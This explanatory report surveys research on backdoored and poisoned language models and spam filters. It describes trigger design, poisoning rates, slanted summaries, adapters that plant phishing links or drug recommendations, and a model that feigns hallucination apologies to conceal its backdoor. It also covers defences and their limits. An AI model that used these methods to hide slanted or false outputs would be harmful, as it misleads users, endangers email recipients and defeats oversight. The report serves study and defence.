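# Harms from backdoored language models: false replies and lost email

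## What a backdoor is and how it could reach a reply or an inbox

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. Without the trigger, the model works as its users expect. The trigger can be an odd string of letters, an ordinary name, a topic or a style of writing. Attackers usually install a backdoor by poisoning, which means adding or altering training data to teach the model something its developer did not intend. The method became known through image recognition. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), Gu and colleagues put a small patch on some training pictures in 2017 and changed their labels. The resulting classifier assigned any picture with the patch to the class they had chosen.

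Such an attack could hurt people outside a laboratory through two uses of language models. Reply generators, such as chatbots, support assistants and automated social media accounts, could give false or slanted answers. Phishing filters, which decide whether an email reaches the inbox, could discard email the recipient wanted.

### How one model learns to write and to sort

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example that "the apple is red" is more probable than "red the apple is". To write, the system picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats.

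The probabilities come from millions or billions of adjustable numbers, the model's parameters. During training, a program runs the model on a passage and computes a penalty called the loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The program then shifts the parameters slightly to lower the loss and repeats the process with the next passage. Developers first train the model on a very large body of general text (pre-training), then on a smaller set made for a purpose, such as customer questions paired with good answers (fine-tuning). According to Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, attackers frequently target fine-tuning. Because the model learns whatever patterns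 lower the loss, rather than following rules written by hand, it can learn a pattern that an attacker has planted in the data as well as it learns any other.

Next-word prediction can also be used to classify text. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a prompt that lists a few film reviews with their labels, then gives a new review and stops just before its label. The classification is whichever label, "Positive" or "Negative", the model assigns the higher probability. An email filter can work the same way with the labels "phishing" and "genuine". *Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) explains that a developer can instead replace the model's last layer with a small one that outputs a score for each class, then fine-tune the result on labelled examples. The same pre-trained model can therefore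 be used in both a chatbot and an email filter.

### The attacker's two aims

An attacker wants the model to misbehave on inputs with the trigger and to behave well on everything else, since a model that fails generally will not stay in use. Li and colleagues write the two aims as a single quantity for training to minimise. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\min_{M^*}\; \sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in D_{\text{clean}}} \ell\big(M^*(x_i),\,y_i\big)\;+\;\sum_{x_j\in D_{\text{poison}}} \ell\big(M^*(x_j\oplus\tau),\,y_t\big)$$

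Here $M^*$ is the backdoored model, $\ell$ is the loss, $\tau$ is the trigger, $x_j\oplus\tau$ is an input that contains the trigger, and $y_t$ is the output the attacker has chosen. The first sum is small when the model gives the right output $y_i$ on clean data, and the second is small when it gives the attacker's output on data with the trigger. For a model that writes text, the loss on each example is a sum over the words of the answer. The attacker does not need to change the training program. If poisoned examples are mixed in with the clean ones, ordinary training minimises both sums, because it fits the model to all the examples.

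Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, point out that the right answer and the attacker's answer conflict on inputs with the trigger, so those inputs must be a small share of the whole or the model cannot be accurate at both tasks. A genuine email, for example, has only one correct label, and a backdoored filter gives the other. A news article, however, has many acceptable summaries, some more favourable to their subject than others. In their later work on "spinning", Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov exploit this by training models whose outputs fit the input and also lean the way the attacker wants. A tester with correctly labelled emails that contain the trigger would see a backdoored filter fail, but a slanted summary can pass the usual quality tests even when the trigger is present.

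Researchers measure the two aims separately. Clean accuracy is how well the backdoored model performs on inputs without the trigger, and attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which it does what the attacker wanted. For example, if a backdoored filter correctly sorts 978 of 1,000 emails without the trigger, its clean accuracy is 97.8%. If an untampered filter gets 980 right, the gap of 0.2 points is too small to cause concern. If the backdoored filter then marks 190 of 200 genuine emails containing the trigger as phishing, its attack success rate is 95%.

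An attack success rate depends on which inputs are counted. Kandpal and colleagues leave out inputs that already belong to the attacker's chosen class, which here are real phishing emails that a sound filter would block anyway. For replies, a person or another model must also judge whether each answer counts as a success. The untampered model may already produce a few such answers, so an attack success rate for slanted replies means little without that baseline. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023), 10% of an unpoisoned model's answers to questions about abortion were negative towards the topic.

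The rate also doesn't measure how many people an attack would reach. To estimate that, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Invitation Trap*, multiply it by how often the trigger occurs in use. If one genuine email in 1,000 contains the trigger, the backdoor makes the filter above lose 95 of every 100,000 genuine emails (0.001 × 0.95). If the filter's ordinary error rate of 2.2% also holds for genuine email, it misplaces about 2,200 of the same 100,000 anyway, so the extra 95 would be hard to notice in the totals. But if the trigger is the name of one clinic, those 95 are nearly all the email the clinic sent.

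### A question put to a reply generator

When someone asks a chatbot to analyse a politician's health care plan, the application puts the question after a system prompt. The system prompt contains standing instructions from the deployer, the organisation that puts the model into use. The application may also fetch relevant documents, and it sends everything to the model as one text. The model writes an answer word by word, and the application displays it.

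A backdoor would sit in the model's parameters, so the system prompt, the question and the documents could all be harmless. In the design that Yan and colleagues studied, the attacker picks a trigger topic, such as a politician, and an instruction, such as to describe that politician negatively. When a question falls under the topic, the model answers as if the question ended with the instruction, and it answers all other questions normally. Yan and colleagues read through the biased replies, which were fluent and relevant, and judged the bias hard to spot without consulting other sources. The deployer would also struggle to spot it, since the logs contain only an ordinary question and a plausible answer. If the reply generator runs a social media account, one person's question can set off the backdoor and thousands of others can read the result.

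### An email on its way to an inbox

Suppose a clinic emails a patient about an appointment. The patient's email provider examines the message's headers (the technical lines that record its origin and route), runs various detectors over the text and links, and classifies the message. Language models already do part of this work. Microsoft uses them in Defender for Office 365 to read an email for the sender's intent, and says the language model alone blocks 140,000 emails a day in which a fraudster poses as a business contact. According to Microsoft's documentation, smaller language models and other classifiers work alongside the large ones. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* describes a language model in Gmail that the company trained on phishing, malware and spam. A diagram in a Cisco white paper shows one arrangement, in which a language model receives a prompt containing the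 text of a suspicious message, its headers and the detectors' findings, and returns the final classification.

These are vendors' accounts of their own products, and none of them concerns a backdoor, but they show where one would sit. In Cisco's diagram, the language model receives only messages already marked as suspicious, so a backdoor there could make it reject only those messages. If the language model can block a message by itself, as Microsoft's figure implies, a backdoor could also block email that nothing else had flagged.

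What people would notice depends on what the filter does after classifying the email. If it puts the clinic's letter in the junk folder, the patient can find it by looking there. Quarantine holds the letter outside the mailbox until someone releases it. In either case, the clinic normally sees a sent email and no answer, because only a rejection tends to produce a failure notice for the sender. An administrator who queries the classification may not learn much about the reason for it. In *Submissions Response Using AI for Enhanced Result Explainability*, a post on Microsoft's blog, soumyamishra (2025) writes that verdicts such as "Threats found" gave limited insight into the reasoning, and announces that a language model will write explanations instead. Unlike the reader of a slanted reply, the patient has no text to check and no reason to search for the letter.

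### Things that look like a backdoor

Models also make mistakes without an attacker. Chatbots state falsehoods, called hallucinations, and filters misjudge honest email. NIST leaves such inaccuracy out of its taxonomy because no adversary causes it. Nobody can tell from a single bad output whether it came from a backdoor or an ordinary error. Wang and colleagues use this in their attack, in which the backdoored model apologises for a hallucination when a user complains. The difference shows only over many inputs, when errors cluster on those that share some feature. Even that may not settle the question. NIST cites a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without further assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features in the data. For example, a filter trained on many scams in one bank's name may also flag the real bank's email, even if nobody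 has tampered with the filter.

Some poisoning installs no trigger. In an early attack on spam filters, which NIST also describes, Nelson and colleagues put long runs of words from legitimate email into spam, so that a filter trained on it began to reject legitimate email in general. People also lose genuine email in this attack, but the filter's accuracy drops visibly, and standard monitoring usually detects the drop. A backdoored model still performs well on clean inputs, which Li and colleagues regard as the key difference between a backdoor and other poisoning. Usage varies, however. Yan and colleagues say in a footnote that their own attack is strictly "targeted poisoning", and that they call it a backdoor loosely because a trigger topic sets it off.

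In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places instructions in the model's input without altering the model, either by typing them directly or by hiding them in a web page or document that the system will fetch. This works because the model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text. An investigator who has kept the logs can find the injected instructions in the input, but after a backdoor attack the logs may contain no such instructions.

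An operator who wants a bot to lie can write the lies into its system prompt and doesn't need a trigger. A backdoor becomes useful when someone else has to believe that the model is honest, such as a company that downloads it or customers who try it out on harmless subjects. This distinction is less clear when the developer is the attacker. Yan and colleagues note that a developer who wanted to sway the public might prefer a backdoor to an explicit instruction, because users can sometimes extract a system prompt from a chatbot and reviewers can read logs.

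### Who supplies the trigger

The attacker supplies the trigger during training. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) includes this step in its formal definition, with a function $g(x,t)$ that applies a trigger $t$ to an input $x$. Once the model is in use, someone else may supply the trigger. In 2020, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov distinguished triggers that the attacker must add to the input, such as a pattern of pixels in a picture, from triggers that other people can supply unknowingly, such as a certain director's name in a film review.

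An attacker can get spam past a backdoored filter by adding the trigger to his own messages, which puts their recipients at risk. *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters* (2023) describes filters that learned to treat a trigger as a sign of genuine email, so spam containing it almost always passed. To make genuine email disappear, the attacker needs a trigger that honest senders already write, such as the name of a firm or a subject. He does not write a clinic's letters, for example, and the clinic has no reason to put a strange string in them.

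Much the same logic applies to replies. An attacker can send a trigger to a public account and let its followers read the answer, but to mislead people in their own conversations he needs a trigger that they will type unprompted. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov accordingly require that a spinning model work on articles the attacker neither wrote nor edited. The trigger can be an ordinary phrase. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) used the names of a film character, a phone and a drink. *Lethe* (2025) calls attacks that respond to a topic or style "triggerless", but this report counts the topic or style as the trigger. *Lethe* also describes backdoors that need several trigger words at once, which makes accidental activation rare. Such backdoors suit an attacker who supplies the words himself, but they would not work for one who depends on strangers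 to type them.

A victim can set off a backdoor without choosing the trigger words. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, trained speech models to misbehave whenever one particular person spoke, whatever that person said. The attacker needs recordings of the target for training, but no access to anything afterwards. The work concerns speech, and a person's writing style may be a much weaker signal than their voice. In the *Invitation Trap* attack of Wang and colleagues, the model offers to explain a further topic, and the user triggers the backdoor by typing an acceptance. A language model played the users in their simulation, so it is unclear how often real people would accept.

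NIST says that backdoors in classifiers require an attacker to control both the training data and the inputs at the time of use and, in its glossary, that a trigger must be rare in normal operation. A deployer who relied on that description might dismiss an attacker who can't send inputs, which would be a mistake when users supply the trigger. NIST does cover queries that contain a trigger word in its chapter on generative models, but classifies them as targeted poisoning.

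Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *ConfGuard* that the model's provider suffers when the attacker triggers the backdoor, and that users suffer when they trigger it themselves. The second claim fits chatbots well, but the first is too narrow, since a spammer who puts the trigger in his own email harms the people who receive it. The word "user" is also unclear for filters, because the sender who writes the trigger into a genuine email may have no dealings with the organisation that runs the filter. Both the sender and the recipient suffer the loss.

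## Laboratory tests on models that write replies

The first backdoored text generators produced a sentence the attacker had written in advance, whatever the input was about. Researchers later trained models to slant a whole summary or opinion, and some tried to work a false recommendation into an otherwise sensible answer. Readers can quickly spot an irrelevant sentence but may never notice a slant. A slant is also harder for researchers to measure, because a program can count a fixed sentence exactly, while measuring a slant requires judgment. This is one reason success rates near 100% mostly come from the crudest outputs.

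### A planted sentence in a translation or an answer

In 2021, Li and colleagues fine-tuned an English-to-French translation model to add a French sentence about an election, and where to find more information, whenever the English text contained a trigger. The rest of the translation stayed correct. One trigger replaced a few letters with lookalike characters that have different computer codes. They poisoned 0.05% of the training data, about 20,000 of 40.8 million sentence pairs, and the backdoored models then added the sentence for nearly all of 1,000 test texts with the trigger. The backdoor did not reduce translation quality on clean text. A clean model scored 44.03 on BLEU, a measure of how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human translator's, and the backdoored models scored 0.32 higher on average.

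However, the trigger was fragile. It worked 99.8% of the time at the start of a text, where it appeared in the training examples, but only 5.7% of the time at the end. Ordinary writers don't type lookalike characters, so the attacker would have to write the English text. An attacker could do this in public posts that people read through a translator, and Li and colleagues suggest that the planted sentence could send those readers to a phishing page. But the planted sentence would often look out of place. In one of their examples, the election is mentioned in a passage about aid budgets.

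Li and colleagues' question-answering model was more limited, since it could only copy its answer from a passage supplied with the question. To make it give a false answer, they had to insert that answer (a proverb about apples) into the passage and put the trigger in the question. Adding 27 poisoned examples to 92,024 clean ones gave an attack success rate of 91%. The backdoored models still answered about 80% of ordinary questions exactly right, roughly as many as before. An attacker who can edit the passage and get people to copy his wording of the question already has a good deal of control. The result is better evidence of how few examples a backdoor needs than of what a chatbot that writes its own answers could be made to say.

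### How a second objective slants a summary

An attacker who wants every summary of news about a politician to sound favourable can't use a fixed sentence, because each article needs a different summary. If the politician is new, there may also be no favourable summaries to put in the training data. In their work on spinning, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov avoided both problems by using another model to score the summaries during training.

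Suppose the attacker wants a positive slant. He takes an ordinary summariser and an ordinary sentiment classifier, and freezes the classifier so that training changes only the summariser. To make articles that contain the trigger, he finds a name that occurs in both an article and its reference summary, and replaces it with the trigger in both. These summaries have no slant, so they only teach the model to keep summarising accurately when the trigger is present.

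Connecting the two models is the difficult part. At each position in the summary, the summariser gives a probability for each of about 50,000 tokens, but the classifier takes actual words as input. Passing on only the most likely word would stall training, because a small change in the probabilities usually leaves that word the same and so doesn't show which way to adjust them.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore skip the choice of a single token. The classifier represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. They average these embeddings, weighting each by the probability the summariser gives its token, and feed the classifier the result, which they call a pseudo-word. If the summariser gives "crisis" a probability of 0.6 and "challenge" 0.4, the pseudo-word lies between the two, a little nearer to "crisis". A slight shift towards "challenge" now makes the classifier's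 output slightly more positive, and training can use this gradient to adjust the summariser. The summariser can still use any wording that fits the article.

The whole penalty that training minimises is:

$$\ell=\alpha\,L_{\text{sum}}(x,y)+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{slant}}(x^*,z)+\frac{1}{c}\Big(\alpha\,L_{\text{sum}}(x^*,\tilde y)+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{slant}}(x,\bar z)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is an article and $y$ its reference summary, while $x^*$ and $\tilde y$ are the same texts with the trigger inserted. The attacker wants the slant $z$, and $\bar z$ is its opposite. $L_{\text{sum}}$ penalises inaccurate summaries, $L_{\text{slant}}$ penalises the wrong slant, and $\alpha$ balances the two. The terms outside the bracket train the model to summarise ordinary articles accurately and to slant its summaries of articles with the trigger. The terms inside the bracket, which $c$ scales down, keep the slanted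 summaries accurate and push ordinary summaries away from the slant.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested this on BART, a model with 140 million parameters, which they trained on 204,045 BBC articles. They tried to make its summaries positive, negative, or supportive of a one-word hypothesis, "success" or "disaster". The table compares the original model with the backdoored one on articles containing the trigger. ROUGE-1, a standard quality score, measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person.

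| Slant | Summaries with the slant, original model | Summaries with the slant, backdoored model | ROUGE-1, original model | ROUGE-1, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 41.2% | 65.3% | 41.7 | 40.2 |
| Negative | 58.8% | 73.6% | 41.7 | 41.2 |
| "Success" | 14.6% | 43.4% | 41.7 | 38.8 |
| "Disaster" | 9.3% | 47.6% | 41.7 | 37.8 |

Without the trigger, the positively slanted model scored 41.9 on ROUGE-1 and wrote positive summaries 40.3% of the time, so it looked much like the original. With the trigger, it still failed to produce a positive summary about a third of the time. Some articles are too grim for a summary that is both positive and coherent, and the effect depended on where in the article the trigger appeared. Across 15 trigger names and words, the gain in positive summaries ranged from 8 to almost 30 percentage points. On a large collection of articles from 38 news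 publishers, the gain was only about 2.5 points.

These percentages probably overstate how often a person would notice the slant. The same classifier steered the training and counted the slanted summaries, and a model can learn to use wording that the classifier counts as slanted but that would not sway a reader. One example of a positive summary reports that "a badass lion" has escaped from a national park.

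ROUGE, on the other hand, understates the change because it counts shared words and doesn't check facts. In the "disaster" version of the lion story, the summary goes beyond slant and adds an apparently invented event, saying that the escape wrecked a tourist's life. Neither the reference summary nor the original model's summary includes this, yet the "disaster" version scores 50.0, compared with 47.6 for the original model's.

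ROUGE scores can also miss changes on clean inputs. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model to slant summaries of patents, the share of positive summaries without the trigger fell from 83.6% to 44.3%, but ROUGE-1 fell by only 0.7. The drop in positive summaries probably occurred because training pushed ordinary summaries away from the slant. A deployer could have detected this large change by comparing the tone of the two models' summaries, but would have seen almost no difference from ROUGE alone.

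An attacker who can't train the victim's model could use a spun model to write slanted examples for someone else's training data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried this with 79,960 favourable summaries, about 28% of the enlarged dataset. A fresh model trained on it wrote positive summaries for 53.7% of articles with the trigger. The slant carried over at about half its original strength, even though a very large share of the data was poisoned.

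Their proposed defence looks for names that change a model's output too much. The defender draws up a list of candidate triggers, inserts each into a set of test articles, and runs the model with and without it. A separate program turns every output into a vector, such that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and the defender averages the distance between the paired outputs for each name. A name is suspicious if

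$$\frac{d-M}{1.4826\times\mathrm{MAD}}>2.24$$

where $d$ is the average distance for that name, $M$ is the median over all the names, and MAD is the median absolute deviation from $M$. The defender doesn't need access to the model's parameters or any idea of what slant to expect.

In a test with 40 company names, the method picked out the trigger in each of three backdoored models. The trigger was the name of a social network, and another social network's name also scored high, so an alarm may not identify the exact target. A bigger weakness is that the defence can only find triggers on its list of names, and each added name requires another run through the whole test set. An attacker can try to evade the defence by keeping the outputs with and without the trigger similar, but that also weakens the slant.

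### Chatbots and conversations

In *Multi-Turn Hidden Backdoor in Large Language Model-powered Chatbot Models*, Chen, Ivanov and colleagues (2024) found that a system prompt disrupted backdoors that depend on a single sentence, so that they often failed to fire when the trigger was present and fired when it was not.

Chen and colleagues responded by spreading the trigger across the conversation. They poisoned 2% of 13,118 everyday dialogues, putting a common interjection or a punctuation mark into each of the user's messages and replacing the chatbot's last reply with an invitation to visit a web address. On DialoGPT, a chatbot with 347 million parameters, six interjections gave an average attack success rate of 99.5%, compared with 97.4% when the trigger appeared only once in the poisoned dialogues. The success rate was at least 96% on all four models they tried. Performance on clean dialogues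 hardly changed. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 4.06 for the backdoored chatbot and 4.07 for the clean one.

The output is again a fixed string, unrelated to what the user is talking about. The test also favored the attacker by counting a success if the address appeared in *any* of the chatbot's replies during a conversation. People do type interjections, but few would put the same one in every message. The attack makes most sense in the scenario Chen and colleagues describe, where the attacker talks to the chatbot himself to collect evidence that it is untrustworthy. The test is weaker evidence about users who come across the backdoor by accident.

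Some chatbots continue to learn from their users after release, so an attacker can poison them by chatting with them. *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) simulated this attack on two chatbots, one based on BART and the other a 400-million-parameter version of Facebook's BlenderBot. Other chatbots played the users. The researchers then retrained the first two chatbots on these conversations, using only the users' messages as examples of good replies, because a chatbot that learned from its own replies would repeat its mistakes.

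The attacker can exploit that rule. His automated account sends a harmless message containing the trigger, waits for the chatbot to respond, and then sends something abusive. In the training data, the abusive message now looks like the right reply when the trigger has just appeared. Weeks and colleagues found that a high success rate was harder to achieve this way than in earlier research on classifiers. The attacker controls only one side of the conversation, and he must influence a model that has learned mostly from clean dialogue.

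They also tried an attack without a trigger, and its results give an idea of how much poison such retraining takes. When 1% of conversations contained abuse, the BART chatbot replied abusively to 0.12% of harmless messages. At 30% of conversations, it did so 22% of the time. BlenderBot, whose developers had trained it on conversations chosen for qualities such as empathy, reached only 7.6%. (The classifier that counted abusive replies missed about a third of abusive text in its own tests, so the real rates may be higher.)

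The abuse had to fit the conversation to have this effect. When Weeks and colleagues used random abusive tweets instead of replies to the chatbot, the BART chatbot's rate at 30% fell from 22% to 1.5%. They note, however, that some repetition in the abusive messages helped the backdoor. False statements could presumably enter a chatbot by the same route, but these experiments tested only abuse.

### A negative opinion on a chosen topic

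Virtual prompt injection, the attack by Yan and colleagues which uses a topic as its trigger, comes closer to political disinformation. The attacker collects questions on the topic, adds an instruction to slant the answer, and has a capable language model answer them. He then deletes the instruction and trains the target model on this poisoned data, which pairs the original questions with the slanted answers. Unlike spinning, this needs no special training method, because a language model can now write the slanted examples that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov lacked.

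Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, re-examined the attack on Llama 2, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. They assumed that the attacker was the model's developer and could poison any share of the fine-tuning data, so they tried 5% to 100%. The topics were abortion, OpenAI and Joe Biden. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, rated how negative each answer was, and they converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The unpoisoned model averaged 0.13.

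With 5% poisoned data, the average rose to 0.25 for abortion, 0.45 for Biden and 0.51 for OpenAI. Poisoning all of the data did not raise the averages further. Training on answers that joined a normal reply to a slanted one brought the abortion average to 0.52. The backdoored models matched the original model's score of 0.46 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

The quality of the poisoned answers seems to matter more than their number. GPT-4 wrote the answers for virtual prompt injection. Das and colleagues instead used slanted answers from Llama 2 itself, with ordinary fine-tuning. Poisoning 5% of the data barely changed the model, which reached 0.44 for Biden and 0.58 for OpenAI only when all the data was poisoned. They suggest that GPT-4's better answers explain the difference, though they did not test this separately.

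Das and colleagues had almost no success in making the model more positive. None of their attacks brought the average negativity score below 0.10. They point out that the original model was already rather positive about all three topics. The scale may also be part of the reason, since it measures negativity, and a neutral answer could score almost as low as a very positive one. An attacker who wants praise for a company may therefore have more success than we can tell from these scores.

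The figure of 0.51 is an average, not an attack success rate of 51%. It could mean that every answer was moderately negative, or that half were hostile and half normal. The experiment shows that a developer can make a model reliably unfavourable to a subject while keeping its general abilities intact. It did not test whether the model would make false claims, and a negative answer can be true.

Das and colleagues also tried to remove the slant. CROW, which fine-tunes the model so that its internal activity changes more smoothly from layer to layer, left much of the negativity from virtual prompt injection in place. CleanGen worked better but required a lot of extra computation. It compares the model's word probabilities with those of a second, trusted model and replaces suspicious words as the model writes its answer.

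### Adapters that insert a link or recommend a drug

Many people who want a specialised model don't fine-tune all of its parameters. They download an adapter, a small set of additional weights that changes how an existing model behaves. Dong, Xue and colleagues, in *The Philosopher’s Stone*, a paper from the 2025 NDSS security conference, showed that an adapter can carry a backdoor. The usual kind leaves each large matrix of weights $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

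$$W' = W+\frac{\alpha}{r}A^{\top}B$$

Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$, whose size depends on the rank $r$; $\alpha$ here is a scaling factor. Dong and colleagues used adapters of rank 8. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, such an adapter has 65,536 adjustable numbers instead of almost 17 million, so an attacker can train one on a single consumer graphics card.

Adapters have so few parameters that they learn the backdoor less easily. Dong and colleagues compared three ways of teaching it. The simplest adds the same trigger and the same planted sentence to some of the training examples. In Polished, a stronger language model rewrites those examples so that the planted content fits the answer. Fusion starts with an adapter trained so heavily on the planted sentence that the adapter produces it even without the trigger. Adding this adapter's weights to those of a harmless one weakens this tendency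 but keeps the backdoor. The attacker doesn't need the harmless adapter's training data, so they can release a backdoored copy of one that is already popular.

Dong and colleagues tested LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters. The planted sentence contained a made-up phishing address, and they counted the share of answers that included it. With 5% of the data poisoned (492 examples), the address appeared in about 50% of the 13-billion-parameter model's answers under the simple attack and nearly 100% under Fusion. Fusion did slightly worse on the largest model, which began the planted sentence but failed to complete the address in roughly 12% of cases. The larger LLaMA models were still generally easier to backdoor than the smallest, so there is no reason to expect size alone to protect newer models.

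The figure of nearly 100% refers to a fixed string, and the rest of the answer can be good. The Polished attack was more deceptive because it produced a false claim fitted to the question. When someone asked how to build a computer, the model's answer described the phishing site as reputable and as covering everything from choosing the parts onwards. On the LLaMA models, Polished was also more effective than the simple attack.

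The medical experiment turned out differently. Dong and colleagues gave ChatGLM2, a Chinese and English model with 6 billion parameters, an adapter for medical questions that would recommend a certain company's drug when the user asked for a drug. Both the drug and the company were placeholders. With 100 poisoned examples, 1% of the data, the simple attack made the model name the drug more than 92.5% of the time, but the model had learned to give the same sentence whatever the patient's complaint. When the stronger model rewrote the examples so that the recommendation varied with the question, the same amount of poison worked less than 20% of the time.

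Dong and colleagues attribute this to repetition. In the rewritten medical data, at least 90% of the planted sentences differed from one another, whereas many in the English data still began the same way, which made them easier to learn. This matches what Weeks and colleagues noticed about repeated abuse. A small amount of poisoned data can teach a model to recite an advertisement, but teaching it to adapt a recommendation to each patient seems to take more.

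On questions without the trigger, the address or drug appeared in fewer than 1% of answers, and accuracy on MMLU dropped by at most 0.04. The adapters did as well as clean ones on tests of truthfulness, and sometimes better, since those tests don't contain the trigger. An attacker could therefore advertise a high truthfulness score without lying. Fusion left one visible flaw when the share of poisoned data was low. On the largest model with 1% poisoned data, 46.5% of ordinary answers mixed two or more languages, compared with 20% for the base model. Dong and colleagues don't regard this as a loss of quality, but users who receive half an answer in another language might.

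A single adapter can affect many models because it also works on versions of the base model that other people have fine-tuned. Dong and colleagues loaded theirs onto 12 such versions. With 30% poisoned data, Fusion produced the address in 80% to 100% of answers on all of them, while the simple attack's rate often fell to almost zero.

Most of the defences they tried did not work well. The weights of a backdoored adapter looked much like those of a clean one trained with the same settings. Further training on clean data, for up to twice as long as the original training, left the success rate high. Scanning showed more promise. They had other language models write 600 questions that might set off the backdoor, but only 22 (3.7%) made the most susceptible model print the address, even though they assumed that the defender knew roughly what kind of request to look for. Still, the successful questions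 had similar wording, which a defender could use to search for the trigger.

In a separate test, Dong and colleagues connected the largest LLaMA model to an email account. When the user asked it to send a routine message, the backdoored model was supposed to send the recipient a note with a link to the attacker's site. The simple attack did this in 45% of cases when the number of poisoned examples was 10% of the clean set, and in 63% when it was 30%. It failed at 50%, and Fusion failed at every setting. The person at risk was the recipient, who never used the model and would have received the link from a colleague's real address.

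These studies' success rates come from automated checks of the output, and none measures whether anyone believed it. Li and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Dong and colleagues searched the output for a particular string. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used classifiers, as did Weeks and colleagues, while Das and colleagues used a language model. Weeks and colleagues considered using human participants for their conversations but used chatbots instead because of the cost and the ethical problems.

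Dong and colleagues recruited 30 volunteers to compare the answers of backdoored and clean models to ten questions. The volunteers slightly preferred the backdoored models' answers and, according to the researchers, could hardly tell which model was which. But for ethical reasons they saw only neutral text, and none of the questions contained the trigger. Their judgements show that people would probably not suspect the adapter in ordinary use. The researchers did not ask them whether they would have clicked on the link or taken the drug.

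## Laboratory tests on filters that sort email

Most backdoor experiments on filters try to get bad messages accepted, which is the error a spammer wants (a false negative). Few aim for false positives, in which the filter blocks a genuine email, although researchers were studying those before anyone had backdoored a language model. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a 2004 report by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. In one test, the share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67%, so a third were genuine.

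### Blocking a rival's bid

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) tested whether a firm competing for a contract could use the customer's spam filter to block rivals' bids. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads, and assumed that the customer regularly retrains it on incoming email. The attacker sends the customer spam containing words that a rival's bid is likely to include, such as the names of the rival, its products and its staff. The customer correctly labels these emails as spam, and the filter learns to associate the words with spam.

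SpamBayes is not a language model. It ignores the order of words and gives each word $w$ a score between 0 (typical of genuine email) and 1 (typical of spam):

$$P_S(w)=\frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S+N_H(w)/N_H}$$

$N_S$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of spam and genuine emails in the training data, and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ are the numbers of each that contain the word. Suppose there are 2,500 of each kind, and the rival's name occurs in 10 genuine emails and no spam. Its score is 0. The filter then trains on 300 attack emails that contain the name, which raises $N_S$ to 2,800 and $N_S(w)$ to 300:

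$$P_S(w)=\frac{300/2800}{300/2800+10/2500}\approx 0.96$$

The filter now treats the name as strong evidence of spam. If the name had occurred in 200 genuine emails instead of 10, the same attack would have raised its score to only 0.57, so a firm that writes often is harder to block this way.

SpamBayes moves the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, but this hardly affects a word found in 310 emails. The filter then combines up to 150 of the most extreme word scores into a score for the whole message, $I=(1+H-S)/2$. $H$ is close to 1 when the words are typical of spam, and $S$ is close to 1 when they are typical of genuine email. By default, a message scoring up to 0.15 counts as genuine and one above 0.9 as spam. The filter marks anything in between as "unsure", and some email programs move those messages out of the inbox too.

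Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on inboxes of 5,000 emails, half of them spam, from a public collection based on the email of the energy company Enron. They chose 20 genuine emails as targets and added 300 attack emails, equal to 6% of the inbox. (The paper gives 16%, which doesn't match its figures.) The result depended on how much of the target email the attacker could guess. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the filter marked 60% of the targets as spam or unsure. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. With only 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

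Guessing only some of the words can be enough because the attack raises the scores of the guessed words much more than it lowers the scores of other words. The other scores fall slightly because there is more spam in total. For example, a word found in 50 spam and 50 genuine emails drops from 0.50 to 0.47.

The researchers also proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, which tests each email before the filter learns from it. The defender draws 20 training emails and 50 test emails at random, trains the filter with and without the new email, and compares the errors. After five rounds, the defender discards the email if including it significantly increases the errors.

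A cruder "dictionary attack" uses spam that contains tens of thousands of common words. In one version, the filter misclassified 36% of genuine email when attack emails made up 1% of its training data. RONI worked perfectly against dictionary attacks. In the test, each attack email reduced the number of genuine emails the filter recognised by at least 6.8 on average, compared with at most 4.4 for ordinary spam, so a simple cut-off separated the two.

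RONI failed against the attack on a chosen email because it tests for harm on old emails, and the attack targets one that has not yet arrived. Few of the old emails resemble a future bid. Any check that relies on past email has this weakness unless the defender can guess the target.

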